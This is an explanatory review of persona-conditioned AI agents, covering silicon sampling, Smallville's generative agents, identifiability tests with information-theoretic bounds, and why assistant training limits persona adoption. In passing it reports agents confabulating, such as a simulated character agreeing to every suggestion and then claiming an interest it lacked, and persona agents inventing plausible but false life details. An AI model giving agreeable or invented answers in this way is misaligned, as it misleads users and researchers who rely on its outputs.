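# Persona-Conditioned Agents as Simulated People, and Whether They Carry the Personas They Are Given

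## What persona-conditioned agents are and what they are used for

A persona-conditioned agent is a computer program that receives a description of a person, called a persona, and is meant to act as that person would. The persona may be a line about someone's age and occupation, a list of personality traits, a short biography, or the person's past answers to a questionnaire. The program may be a language model, which writes text, or a learned control policy, which picks moves in a game or simulation. Such agents serve as characters in games, as trial users of websites, and as substitutes for survey respondents whom a researcher would otherwise have to find, pay and interview.

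Describing a person in a model's prompt does not guarantee that the model will answer as that person would. If the prompt describes a retired farmer, the model may give the same answer it would have given without the description, or it may give one that sounds like a farmer but that few farmers would give. Most of the difficulty in studying persona-conditioned agents is telling these two failures apart.

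### Language models, policies and trajectories

A language model is a program that continues text. Formally, it is a conditional probability distribution, $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". Prompting with a persona works the same way on a larger scale, since the description sits at the start of the text and shifts the probabilities of whatever follows.

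Control policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that rates how things are going, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. OpenAI's introductory page *Part 1* writes this as $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, meaning that in situation $s_t$ the agent draws its action $a_t$ from a set of probabilities. A trajectory is the record of a run, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. For a game character, it might be: at home and hungry, eats; at home and fed, goes to the office; at the office and lonely, chats with a colleague.

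Persona conditioning adds one more input to the rule, so that the probability of an action depends on the situation and on the persona $p$. The probability of a whole trajectory is then

$$P(\tau \mid p) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t, p),$$

where $\rho_0$ is the chance of starting in a given situation and the middle term is the way the world responds to an action. The persona appears only in the last term. A door opens in the same way for whoever pushes it, so a trajectory can reveal the persona only through the agent's choices, and only in situations where different personas would choose differently. An agent that is starving, with one refrigerator in reach, will eat whatever its persona, and an observer learns nothing from that step. The same holds for questionnaires if one treats the question as the situation and the chosen option as the action. A question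 that everybody answers alike carries no trace of who answered it.

### One persona, two ways in

Take a very short persona: "an introverted accountant who prioritizes learning." The phrase comes from Hong (2026), in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, a study of characters for life-simulation games. (An NPC is a non-player character, one that the game controls.)

An agent can be given a persona as text in its prompt. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) does this with a simple template. A standing instruction casts the model as a person with the given persona who has to complete a survey, and asks it to respond "as this person would in real life, not as an AI". The persona description comes next, followed by the survey questions and a request to think step by step and choose one numbered option. If the description is of the accountant, the model is supposed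 to answer questions about passwords or app permissions as she would. To simulate another respondent, the researcher changes the description but not the model.

The persona can also be supplied as a vector, a list of numbers. A policy that steers a game character usually takes in quantities such as position, time of day and hunger rather than sentences. Hong therefore runs the persona text once through a separate language model that turns it into 1,024 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. A small learned layer reduces these to 64 numbers, which the policy receives at every step along with the character's situation. The same policy controls the accountant and every other character in the town, using a different set of 64 numbers for each.

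Speed is the main reason for this design. A real-time game has roughly 16 to 33 milliseconds for each frame. On Hong's benchmark, a small language model that chose every action itself needed 43.7 milliseconds per decision, while the policy needed about two. The drawback is that the policy receives only the numbers, not the words of the persona description, so it loses whatever the numbers leave out. Hong found that similarity of occupation counted for more than similarity of personality in the raw 1,024 numbers. The learned layer exists partly to correct that.

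Developers can also train a persona, or the general ability to hold one, into a language model's internal parameters.

### Where the idea came from

Designers used personas before programs could act on them. In the early 1990s, software designers began to turn user interviews into a few archetypal people, each with a name, a back story and a set of concerns, so that a design team could imagine how each would react to a new screen. Game designers later built "play personas" from records of how people had played. Both kinds of persona helped designers imagine people's behavior, but designers still had to guess what a persona would do in a new situation, such as a level nobody had played yet.

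Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, removed the guessing by letting the persona play. Their game, MiniDungeons 2, puts a hero on a grid of 10 by 20 tiles with monsters, treasure, potions, traps and an exit. They wrote four player types by hand: the Runner, the Monster Killer, the Treasure Collector and the Completionist. Each is a formula that scores a position in the game. The Monster Killer's is

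$$U = 0.7 \times \text{share of monsters slain} + 0.3 \times \text{closeness to the exit},$$

with 5 subtracted if the hero is dead. The Treasure Collector has the share of treasure opened in place of monsters slain, and the Runner cares only about nearing the exit and loses 0.01 for each step. A search algorithm tries out sequences of moves, plays ten random moves beyond each, and keeps the line that the formula scores best. These "procedural personas" were meant as synthetic playtesters, for a designer who wants to see quickly how a new level plays for people with different tastes.

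Here the persona is the agent's goal, so there is no separate description for the agent to ignore, though the search may still pursue the goal badly. Holmgård and colleagues chose the four types from design experience and intuition. The agents can show what a level offers a treasure hunter, but not how many players are treasure hunters.

With large language models, researchers moved from simulating invented types to simulating real populations. Argyle and colleagues started from a common criticism of such models, that they reproduce the biases of their training text. They argued that a model contains many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that a suitable prompt can elicit the biases of a particular group. They turned the survey records of thousands of real Americans into first-person back stories ("Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong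 Republican") and had GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continue the text, for instance by completing a sentence about how the speaker had voted.

They named the procedure silicon sampling. The people whose writing fills the internet are a skewed sample of any country, so an unprompted model gives a skewed picture of its opinions. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a background, the overall vote depends on $P(V \mid B)$, how people of each background vote, and on $P(B)$, how common each background is. Drawing the back stories from a nationally representative survey repairs $P(B)$. It does nothing for $P(V \mid B)$, which has to be right in the model already. For that property Argyle and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic fidelity": the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in the human groups it is supposed to represent. They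 set four conditions for it:

- people cannot distinguish the model's responses from human ones;
- people who see the responses can infer key elements of the back story;
- the responses follow naturally from the back story;
- the responses show the same relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

GPT-3's simulated voters gave Donald Trump a 0.432 probability of support in 2016, compared with 0.477 among the matching survey participants, and individual simulated votes agreed with the real ones 87% of the time. But the back stories included party identification and ideology, which make most votes easy to guess. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans. Among pure independents, whose back stories reveal the least about their votes, it was 62% in 2016 and 53% in 2020, the latter barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues also limited their claim to groups, writing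 that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

Argyle and colleagues' second condition, backward continuity, is an early form of the question that identifiability tests later formalized. GPT-3 and human survey participants had each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to read the lists and guess whether each writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. The readers were right 52.8% of the time for GPT-3's lists and 60.1% for the human ones, compared with 33% by chance. So the persona did show in the output, though somewhat less clearly than party shows in what real people write. Readers could identify real people's party only moderately well from four words, so a model whose lists revealed the party 95% of the time would have been less like people.

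*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used prompted personas to simulate daily life rather than answers to a questionnaire. The researchers placed 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville and wrote a one-paragraph description of each. John Lin, for example, keeps the pharmacy, loves to help people, and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. The paragraph supplies the character's first memories. The program then logs what the character does and notices, and before each decision it retrieves the entries that score highest on recency, importance and relevance. The language model also drafts plans for the day and periodically draws broader conclusions ("reflections") from recent entries, which are added to the log. In the best-known episode, the researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's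 Day party. Over two simulated days the invitation reached twelve other characters, and five of them came to the right place at the right time.

Park and colleagues measured how believable the characters were. They interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers against those from stripped-down versions of the program and from hired workers who wrote in character. The full program ranked highest, ahead of the human writers. The result is evidence of convincing fiction but not of accuracy, because there is no real Isabella to compare with. The characters also didn't always keep to their personas. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading that had nothing to do with her interests, and she later claimed a great interest in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that this came from the training that makes chat models polite and cooperative.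 They recommended that generative agents never substitute for real human input in studies and design work.

### Characters and stand-ins

People now use persona-conditioned agents for two sorts of work, and the standard of success differs between them.

A game character has to be recognisable. Hong gives the example of a gregarious chef and a reclusive artist, who both need to eat, sleep and see people but should do so in visibly different ways. Designers usually write each character's decision rules by hand, and the work grows with every character added, so an agent that needs only two or three sentences of description is appealing. The agent succeeds if players can tell the chef from the artist and the chef is still in character a week later, whether or not real chefs are gregarious.

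An agent that stands in for real people has to respond as they would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common arrangements in behavioural research. In one, the researcher prompts a model with background traits such as age, gender and education, describes an experimental condition, and asks how this type of person would respond. In the other, the prompt contains one person's past survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information, and the model acts as that person's "digital twin". Commercial testing uses similar agents. *PersonaEval* (2026) lists agents that try out live websites in their thousands, fill prototype social networks, and take part in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page, on real shopping sites. An agent can find a broken checkout button without imitating anyone accurately,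 but it is a stand-in in the full sense when its clicks are supposed to predict which page will sell more.

A stand-in produces a forecast. Porter (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, an opinion piece for campaign professionals, describes a model that is given the profile of a 52-year-old suburban Republican woman and returns a convincing account of her views, though no voter gave that answer. Porter worries because the answer sounds reasonable, whereas an absurd one would prompt someone to check. This worry is fair at present, since Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly.

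Doing one of these jobs better can mean doing the other worse. Making every simulated conservative a little more conservative and every liberal a little more liberal would make the personas easier to recognise but the survey less accurate. And if two groups of real people mostly agree, an accurate pair of agents will agree too, and observers won't be able to tell them apart. A high recognition score is therefore a good sign for a game studio, but a pollster can't tell from it whether the agents are accurate.

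Whether an agent carries its persona, and whether that is of any use, comes down to four questions:

1. Does the behaviour change when the persona changes?
2. Can an observer tell from the behaviour alone which persona the agent received? Behaviour can vary with the persona too slightly, or too haphazardly, for anyone to trace it back.
3. Does the behaviour match that of the real people whom the persona describes?
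4. Is the match good enough for the decision that rests on it? A rough likeness may do for choosing which of several draft experiments to run on human participants, and be worthless for reporting what share of voters support a law.

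## How an identifiability test works

An identifiability test checks whether an observer can recognise an agent's persona from its behaviour. The test is simple because the experimenter assigns the personas and so knows the right answers. The experimenter gives each agent a persona from a fixed set, puts all the agents through the same situations and records what they do. The experimenter then removes anything that states the persona outright, such as an answer beginning "As a retired farmer, I". An observer, called the reader, sees a record and guesses the persona behind it. The reader may be a person or a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories. Finally, the experimenter compares the number of right guesses with the number expected from random guessing.

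Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, ran this kind of test on seventeen agents, each imitating a member of the committee that sets US interest rates. All the agents used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each had its member's biography in the prompt and could also draw on a few of the member's public statements, which a search program picked to suit the question. The agents answered the same thirty questions about monetary policy, and a classifier learned to identify which agent gave each answer. Random guessing would be right 5.9% of the time. When the agents had only their biographies, the classifier was right 13% of the time on average, and it did worse than chance for five agents. When they also had three retrieved statements per question, it was right 48% of the time, and at least 30% of the time for every agent.

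The figure for the worst agent matters because an average can hide agents that nobody recognises. Helm and Dassori therefore define identifiability by the hardest case. If $R_i(h^*)$ is the best classifier's error rate on persona $i$, a set of $n$ personas is identifiable when

$$\max_i R_i(h^*) < 1 - \frac{1}{n},$$

that is, when the classifier beats chance on every one of them.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it only needs each agent to behave in its own consistent way. If the agent of a member who favours high interest rates always argued for low ones, and vice versa, the classifier would learn the swap and score just as well. A human reader who has only the persona descriptions and a record must instead find behaviour that fits one description better than the others. In the study by Argyle and colleagues, people guessed party membership from four-word lists in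 this way, and they would have guessed wrong if the behaviour had been swapped.

### Formats and their chance levels

In the simplest format, two-way forced choice, the reader sees one record and two persona descriptions and picks the one that matches. A random guess is right 50% of the time. Thirty people did this for Hong's game characters and were right 68.0% of the time. With $N$ personas to choose from, chance falls to $1/N$. In top-$k$ retrieval, the reader names $k$ candidates and scores a hit if the true persona is among them, so chance is $k/N$. This gives some credit to a reader who narrows sixty characters down to three similar ones but would pick the wrong one of the three.

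In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models play 75 personas (40 fictional characters and 35 real public figures). Each agent filled in a personality questionnaire about itself, chose what to do in thirty short scenarios and answered eighteen open questions. All three formats produced scores on the same six traits. Because scores from different formats are hard to compare by eye, the test was whether an agent's behaviour could be matched to its own questionnaire scores among all 75 sets. The match was right 15% of the time for the scenarios and 10% for the open answers, compared with 1.3% by chance.

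Zhang and colleagues also measured where the true persona ranked among all 75. For the scenarios, it was on average 14% of the way down the list, where chance would put it halfway. The same method that picked the true persona out of 75 only 15% of the time would therefore be right about 86% of the time if it had to choose between the true persona and one other drawn at random. The 15% figure was low even though an agent's behaviour correlated with its self-description at between 0.74 and 0.92, depending on how the researchers had described the persona to it. Six trait scores are presumably too few to separate 75 people, many of whom have similar profiles.

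The score expected by chance sometimes has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues did this by shuffling the persona labels 10,000 times, so that labels had no relation to behaviour, and recomputing the score after each shuffle. Across all combinations of model and description type, the scenario test had about 231 right matches in 1,500, compared with about 20 after shuffling.

In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) gave nine language models five invented personality profiles and had them write ranked lists in reply to open questions. A classifier given the output of all nine models together picked the right profile only 10.1% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing among five. But the same classifier scored only 2.4% with shuffled labels, which showed that the profiles had left a trace. The underlying model left a much stronger trace, and the classifier could name the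 model 87.7% of the time. When Wigler and Tsfasman tested each model separately, accuracy on the profiles rose to 32.3%. An experimenter who runs different personas on different models therefore risks measuring how recognisable the models are.

### Similarity instead of guessing

A test can also skip the guess and measure whether runs with the same persona resemble each other more than runs with different personas. Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*, did this for crowd testing, in which companies have many people try an app and report bugs. They drew nine personas from 1,500 records of real crowd testers. Each persona combines a mindset (methodical or wandering), a strategy (clicking around, concentrating on the app's main functions, or filling in fields) and a typing habit (short valid entries, long valid ones, or invalid ones).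 An agent with each persona then did one task in each of fifteen mobile apps, repeating each task five times.

To compare two runs, the researchers wrote every action as a short phrase, such as "click save button", and turned each phrase into a vector. A neural network then condensed the sequence of vectors into a single list of 256 numbers, so that the order of the actions counted as well as their content. The similarity of two runs, $\text{sim}$, is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. If $\tau^M_1, \dots, \tau^M_5$ are the five runs of persona $M$ on a task, the within-persona similarity is the average over the ten pairs of runs, and the between-persona similarity of $M$ and $N$ is the average over the twenty-five pairs that take one run from each:

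$$W(M) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(\tau^M_i, \tau^M_j), \qquad B(M,N) = \frac{1}{25} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} \text{sim}(\tau^M_i, \tau^N_j).$$

$W$ was close to or above 0.9 for most personas. Persona B and Persona C are both methodical but differ in strategy and typing habit, and the similarity between them ranged from 0.27 to 0.67 across the tasks.

Yu and colleagues included an agent without a persona as a control. Its five runs had similarities to each other between 0.31 and 0.70, about as low as those between B's runs and C's. Low similarity between two personas is therefore weak evidence that the personas have any effect. The better evidence is that an agent's runs were far more alike when it had a persona.

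But an agent can behave consistently, and differently from agents with other personas, without fitting its description. To check the fit, Yu and colleagues showed anonymised videos of the runs to twenty people with software testing experience, who rated how well each persona profile matched on a scale from 1 to 10. The intended profiles averaged 8.35 for mindset, 8.70 for strategy and 8.80 for typing habit. These averages are high, but Yu and colleagues don't report averages for the wrong profiles, which the raters may have scored just as highly. The result would be easier to interpret if the raters had been required to choose one profile.

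### Mutual information and Fano's inequality

The percentage of correct guesses depends on how many personas the reader chooses from and how skilled the reader is. Mutual information measures how much the behaviour reveals about the persona, in bits, regardless of the test's format or the reader.

Let $P$ be the persona and $B$ the recorded behaviour. With $N$ equally likely personas, a reader who has seen nothing faces an uncertainty of $H(P) = \log_2 N$ bits, roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it would take to single out the right one. Seeing the behaviour leaves an average uncertainty of $H(P \mid B)$. Mutual information is the difference:

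$$I(P;B) = H(P) - H(P \mid B) = \sum_{p,b} P(p,b)\, \log_2 \frac{P(b \mid p)}{P(b)}.$$

It is zero if the agents behave the same way regardless of persona, and $\log_2 N$ if each record could have come from only one of the $N$ agents.

Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, turns this quantity into a limit on accuracy. Suppose that a reader is wrong with probability $e$, and that someone who knows only the reader's guess wants to work out the true persona. That person first has to learn whether the guess was right, which takes at most $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits on average. In the fraction $e$ of cases where the guess was wrong, the person must also learn which of the other $N-1$ personas was the true one, at a cost of at most $\log_2(N-1)$ bits. The uncertainty that the behaviour leaves open cannot be greater than the two costs together:

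$$H(P \mid B) \le h(e) + e \log_2 (N-1).$$

In a rougher version that is easier to use, no reader's accuracy can exceed $(I+1)/\log_2 N$. If behaviour carries one bit of information about the persona and there are 1,024 personas, which is ten bits of uncertainty, the best possible reader is right at most 20% of the time. Adding personas to a test without making behaviour more informative about them must eventually lower accuracy, however good the classifier is.

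The inequality also works in reverse. From a reader's accuracy one can calculate the least information that the behaviour must have carried:

$$I(P;B) \ge \log_2 N - h(e) - e \log_2 (N-1).$$

This helps when similar accuracy scores reflect different levels of performance. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier correctly identified the speaker among 43 personas 32.6% of the time. Wigler and Tsfasman obtained almost the same accuracy with five profiles. The table applies the formula to both results and to two of the tests above, assuming all personas are equally likely.

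| Test | Personas | Chance | Accuracy | Multiple of chance | Least information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* | 43 | 2.3% | 32.6% | 14 | 0.88 bits |
| Zhang and colleagues, scenarios | 75 | 1.3% | 15% | 11 | 0.34 bits |
| Helm and Dassori, three statements | 17 | 5.9% | 48% | 8 | 1.01 bits |
| Wigler and Tsfasman, one model at a time | 5 | 20% | 32.3% | 1.6 | 0.06 bits |

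The two scores of about 32% correspond to very different amounts of information. Researchers often report the multiple of chance, which can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues' result is higher than Helm and Dassori's by that measure, but it guarantees only a third as much information. The figures in the last column are minimums, since a better reader might have extracted more information from the same records. They also can't be used to rank the agents, because a record is a single answer in Helm and Dassori's test and thirty scenario choices in Zhang and colleagues'.

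### Why real people should take the same test

An agent's answers can carry too much information about its persona. Suppose 60% of real people in group A and 40% in group B say yes to a yes-or-no question. A reader who sees one answer does best by guessing A after a yes and B after a no, and is right 60% of the time. If a model simulates both groups, and 95% of its A agents and 5% of its B agents say yes, the same rule is right 95% of the time. One answer from an agent then carries 0.71 bits of information about the group, compared with 0.03 bits for an answer from a real person.

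If the groups are the same size, half of the real people and half of the agents say yes. A researcher who compares only the totals will find that the simulation matches perfectly.

Asking more questions makes the difference more dramatic. Take five independent questions of this sort and let the reader go with the majority. If $q$ is the accuracy on one answer, the accuracy on five is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k},$$

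which comes to 68.3% for the people and 99.9% for the agents. A reader would need roughly 65 such answers from a real person to be as sure of the group as after a single answer from an agent.

The agents in this example score far above chance, but the test also needs a human baseline. To get one, the experimenter puts real people who fit the profiles through the same situations and treats their records in the same way, and the same reader guesses from those records. Here the baseline is 60%. Agents that score 95% are exaggerating the difference between the groups, and agents that score 52% have lost most of it. Argyle and colleagues had such a baseline for their word lists, and the simulated writers scored somewhat below it.

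An agent can match the baseline and still be wrong. If the simulated A group said yes 40% of the time and the simulated B group 60%, a trained classifier would again be right 60% of the time, even though the model had reversed the two groups. Comparison with the baseline can show that the simulated groups differ too much or too little, but checking that they differ in the right way requires comparing the simulated answers with the real ones.

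Helm and Dassori had a human comparison for a separate measure, which they call detectability. They took real statements by each committee member, gave the agent the opening words and had it write the rest. A classifier then tried to tell the agent's versions from the real ones. The score is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it is always right. With three retrieved statements, the agents averaged 0.23. Two batches of a member's own real statements scored 0.15 against each other, so 0.15 is about the best score an imitation could be expected to get. Detectability and identifiability showed no significant correlation across the seventeen members (Kendall's $\tau = -0.17$), so agents that were easier to identify were not reliably easier or harder to tell from the real members.

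Helm and Dassori could compare their identifiability scores only with chance, because the real members never answered the thirty questions. This makes some of the scores hard to judge. The easiest agent to recognise, with 93% of its answers correctly attributed, had the smallest record, at 83 passages. The committee chair's agent had 9,855 passages and was among those that were hard to recognise. Helm and Dassori's explanation is that the chair and the governors have the longest records but mostly take the same line. If so, the chair's agent was hard to recognise because it was accurate. Another possible explanation is that an agent with few passages repeats them, which makes it easy to recognise. A baseline from the real members' own answers would help to decide between the two.

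### What can spoil a test

The most obvious problem is that an agent may reveal its persona by repeating its profile. Deleting sentences such as "I am an accountant" does not solve this, because an agent whose profile mentions curiosity may still put curiosity on every list it writes. Wigler and Tsfasman removed list items close in meaning to the wording of the profile, in three increasingly strict rounds, and had the classifier guess again. Accuracy fell from 32.3% to 31.8%, then 30.3%, then 28.4%, with chance at 20%, so echoes of the profile accounted for about a third of the margin over chance. Personas were also easier to recover from models whose lists echoed their profiles more, with a correlation of 0.80.

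It isn't clear how much to delete. Real farmers talk about the weather, so an experimenter who cuts every mention of it removes behaviour along with the label. Reporting accuracy at several levels of strictness, as Wigler and Tsfasman do, seems the best solution. The classifier in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* uses words, word pairs and short runs of letters, so it can detect a job title as easily as a way of thinking, and its 32.6% score could come from either.

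The choice of alternatives can also determine the result in advance. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) compares fuller profiles with bare ones that give little more than age, gender and occupation, and measures how well the simulated personalities fall into one cluster per persona. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score rose from 0.73 with the bare profiles to 0.98 with the fuller ones. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs of similar personas, because very different personas separated well even with bare profiles. Someone who tested only very different personas, such as a timid librarian and a boisterous salesman, would wrongly conclude that adding detail to a profile doesn't help. Similar personas are therefore more informative alternatives, and researchers who use a two-way test should report how they chose the wrong option.

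Another problem arises when the reader is trained together with the agent. Hong trains a game policy alongside an encoder, a second network that learns to match each trajectory to its persona, and the training adjusts the policy to help the encoder succeed. The two may settle on a signal that means nothing to anyone else, such as having every introverted character take two steps to the left. Hong uses this same encoder as the reader in some of the top-3 tests. A high score there shows that the persona affected the trajectory, but not that a player would notice it. Testing that requires a reader that had no part in the training, so the answers from the thirty people in Hong's forced-choice test are better evidence for a game.

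Agents and classifiers can both memorise, so a test needs material that neither was trained on. An agent trained on a list of personas is tested on held-out personas, which were not on that list. In Hong's main test, the sixty held-out personas had four occupations that were absent from training (HR manager, professor, data scientist and chef) but fifteen personality types that had appeared in it. Success shows that the policy can give a known temperament to a character with a new job. To test whether it can handle a new temperament, Hong held out personality types instead. Classifiers also need to be tested on new questions. Wigler and Tsfasman left out one question at a time while fitting theirs and tested it on that question, so that it could not rely on remembering what each profile had listed under "meaning of life".

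Finally, the record may be too coarse to show the trait. Hong's thirty readers saw only a sequence of plain action labels. They did well overall, but on five of the thirty items fewer than 40% of them chose the right persona. Guessing between the two options would have given about 50%, so those records must have pointed towards the wrong persona. A careful eater and a hurried one look the same if the record contains only "eat". Hong proposes also showing readers the time of day, the place, who else was nearby and how the action was done. A record can't contain more information about the persona than the behaviour it was made from, and it may contain much less. When readers fail with a coarse record, we therefore can't tell whether the agent ignored its persona or the experimenter left out the details that would have shown it.

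### When several lives share one profile

If an agent was never given the information that distinguishes two people, even a perfect reader with a perfect record of the agent cannot recover the difference. He and Yu (2026) build a theorem on this in *The Situated Identity Test*. Their example is an agent called Mara, a thirty-year-old software engineer from Montana. Two quite different lives fit that description. One Mara spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia. The other developed cryptographic protocols in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. An agent given only the shared profile may well describe a charming tea shop when asked where it found the best matcha near Kyoto's Kamo River. That answer is in character for both Maras but false for the one who has never been to Asia.

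Suppose that $m$ life histories share a profile $s$, and take a question $q$ on which they call for different answers. Let $A_i$ be the set of answers that are acceptable for history $i$. The theorem requires three things:

- the agent knows nothing about its identity beyond the profile;
- the question and everything else in the prompt are the same for all $m$ histories;
- no answer is acceptable for two of the histories.

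The proof takes two steps. Since the agent's input is identical in all $m$ cases, it draws its answer $a$ from the same probabilities whichever life it is supposed to have led. And since the sets $A_i$ don't overlap, the chances that $a$ falls into each of them add up to at most 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Pr[a \in A_i] \le 1, \qquad \text{so the average is at most } \frac{1}{m}.$$

For the two Maras, the limit is 50%. An agent that always claims the years in Kyoto reaches it by scoring 100% for one Mara and zero for the other. An agent that evades the question may score zero for both. In the terms used above, given the profile, the mutual information between the life history and the answer is zero.

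The limit applies only to questions whose answers differ between the two lives. An agent with just the profile may still answer well when asked how to mend a bicycle chain. The limit also disappears once the agent has information that distinguishes the two people, even a name that only one of them has, provided the agent can connect the name with the facts. He and Yu state that their result does not limit every persona-conditioned agent to 50%.

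He and Yu ran a small pilot with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It covered two pairs of lives and 22 questions, ten of which meet the conditions of the theorem. On those ten, agents with only the profile never gave the answer that belonged to their assigned life. Agents that also had the life history, whether in full, through a search program or as structured notes, gave that answer 87.5% to 100% of the time. The full design has 25 pairs and about 10,000 questions.

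The theorem allows a score of up to 50%, so the zero is lower than it requires. Nearly all of the models' failures fitted neither life, and only Claude Opus 5 sometimes gave the answer that belonged to the other life, in 8.3% of cases. The zero therefore reflects how these two models respond when they lack the facts, which the theorem does not determine. The scoring adds some uncertainty, because a program judged the answers by looking for set patterns in the text. When He and Yu corrected its mistakes, the verdict changed on 69 of 384 responses. The pilot also had only ten relevant questions, too few to show which way of storing a life history works best.

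The theorem matters for ordinary identifiability tests because they usually give each persona a different profile. A reader might match every agent to its persona, but the agents would still be unable to represent the differences between two people who share a profile. Many people share the same age, sex, education and party.

### Recognising an agent by what it calls itself

*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) uses the word identifiability differently, to mean whether an agent remains the same agent from one run to the next. Perrier and Bennett start an agent $N$ times from the same prompt, ask it each time who it is, and compare each answer with a reference description $r$ that fits the prompt. The score is $n_r/N$, where $n_r$ is the number of answers close enough to $r$ to count as a match, and $r$ is whichever suitable description gives the highest score. The score was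 0 in all five of their experiments, which used agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Yet in four of the five, the agent had a perfect score for consistency, which measures how far its answers agree when the wording of a question changes. Perrier and Bennett conclude that the agents could not reliably state their name and role, but add that a less strict matching rule might change the result. Scores of 0 in all five experiments do suggest that the rule was too strict.

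Perrier and Bennett's measure relies on the agent's self-description, which the experimenter removes in an identifiability test, and nobody has to guess which of several personas the agent was given. An agent that introduced itself in every run as Mara, a software engineer from Montana, would get a perfect score. If it then answered every question just as the farmer and the accountant did, a reader who saw only those answers could do no better than chance at telling which were Mara's.

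## How a prompted language model takes on a persona, and where the persona fails to reach

Language models often behave like that last agent. They readily introduce themselves as the persona, then answer many questions as they would have without it. This is partly because a chat model already plays a character before anyone gives it a persona.

### The assistant underneath

A language model first learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, so it can continue a farmer's speech or a pirate's. Developers then train it on curated conversations and ratings of its answers to respond as one character, a helpful and harmless AI assistant. A persona prompt describes someone else for this assistant to speak as. The description makes words that fit the persona more probable, but it doesn't undo the assistant training.

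How far the description moves an answer depends on how strongly the model already leaned. Let $p$ be the persona, $q$ the question, and $a$ and $b$ two possible answers. For any consistent set of probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(a \mid p, q)}{P(b \mid p, q)} = \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(b \mid q)} \times \frac{P(p \mid a, q)}{P(p \mid b, q)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the model's preference between the answers when it has no persona. The second is how much better the description fits with $a$ than with $b$. Suppose a model without a persona is 99 times as likely to praise a friend's poem as to mock it, and the description of an abrasive boxer fits mockery 20 times better than praise. An agent given this persona will still praise the poem about five times out of six. When the description is irrelevant to a choice, the second ratio is 1 and the agent chooses as the model would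 without a persona. Chat models don't follow this formula exactly, because their later training rewards certain kinds of answer. But the formula shows how a persona can change the probabilities a lot without much changing what the agent usually does.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after assistant training. The trained versions scored about one and a half standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness, and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism, the tendency to worry. An assistant model therefore has to move further from its default to play an anxious, quarrelsome or narrow-minded persona than a calm and friendly one.

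Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default character inside three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, asked every role the same 240 questions, and averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) over each role's answers. Each average gave the role a position in a space of many dimensions. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most had bards, ghosts and hermits towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The ordinary assistant was almost at the consultants' end. One of the models was also available in a version without assistant training, and its main directions were nearly identical. The range of characters therefore seems to come from the text the model first learned from, and later training seems to determine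 the assistant's place within that range.

The models tended to adopt roles close to the assistant only partly. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. After they added a vector that pushed its activations away from the assistant persona, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push produced "C-17", who prays to the god of the code. Moving a model away from the assistant evidently doesn't by itself move it towards the right persona. Partial adoption matters for simulated respondents because many personas in surveys and product tests are ordinary professionals of this sort.

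### What to put in the prompt

A trait list, such as "Agreeableness: High", is short and easy to vary, but the model must infer how an agreeable person would behave. A demographic profile gives age, sex or occupation, so the model must infer the traits too. A biography supplies facts, which an agent needs to answer questions like He and Yu's about Mara's travels. Example answers show the persona's voice directly, but the model must still infer which features of those answers to apply to a new question.

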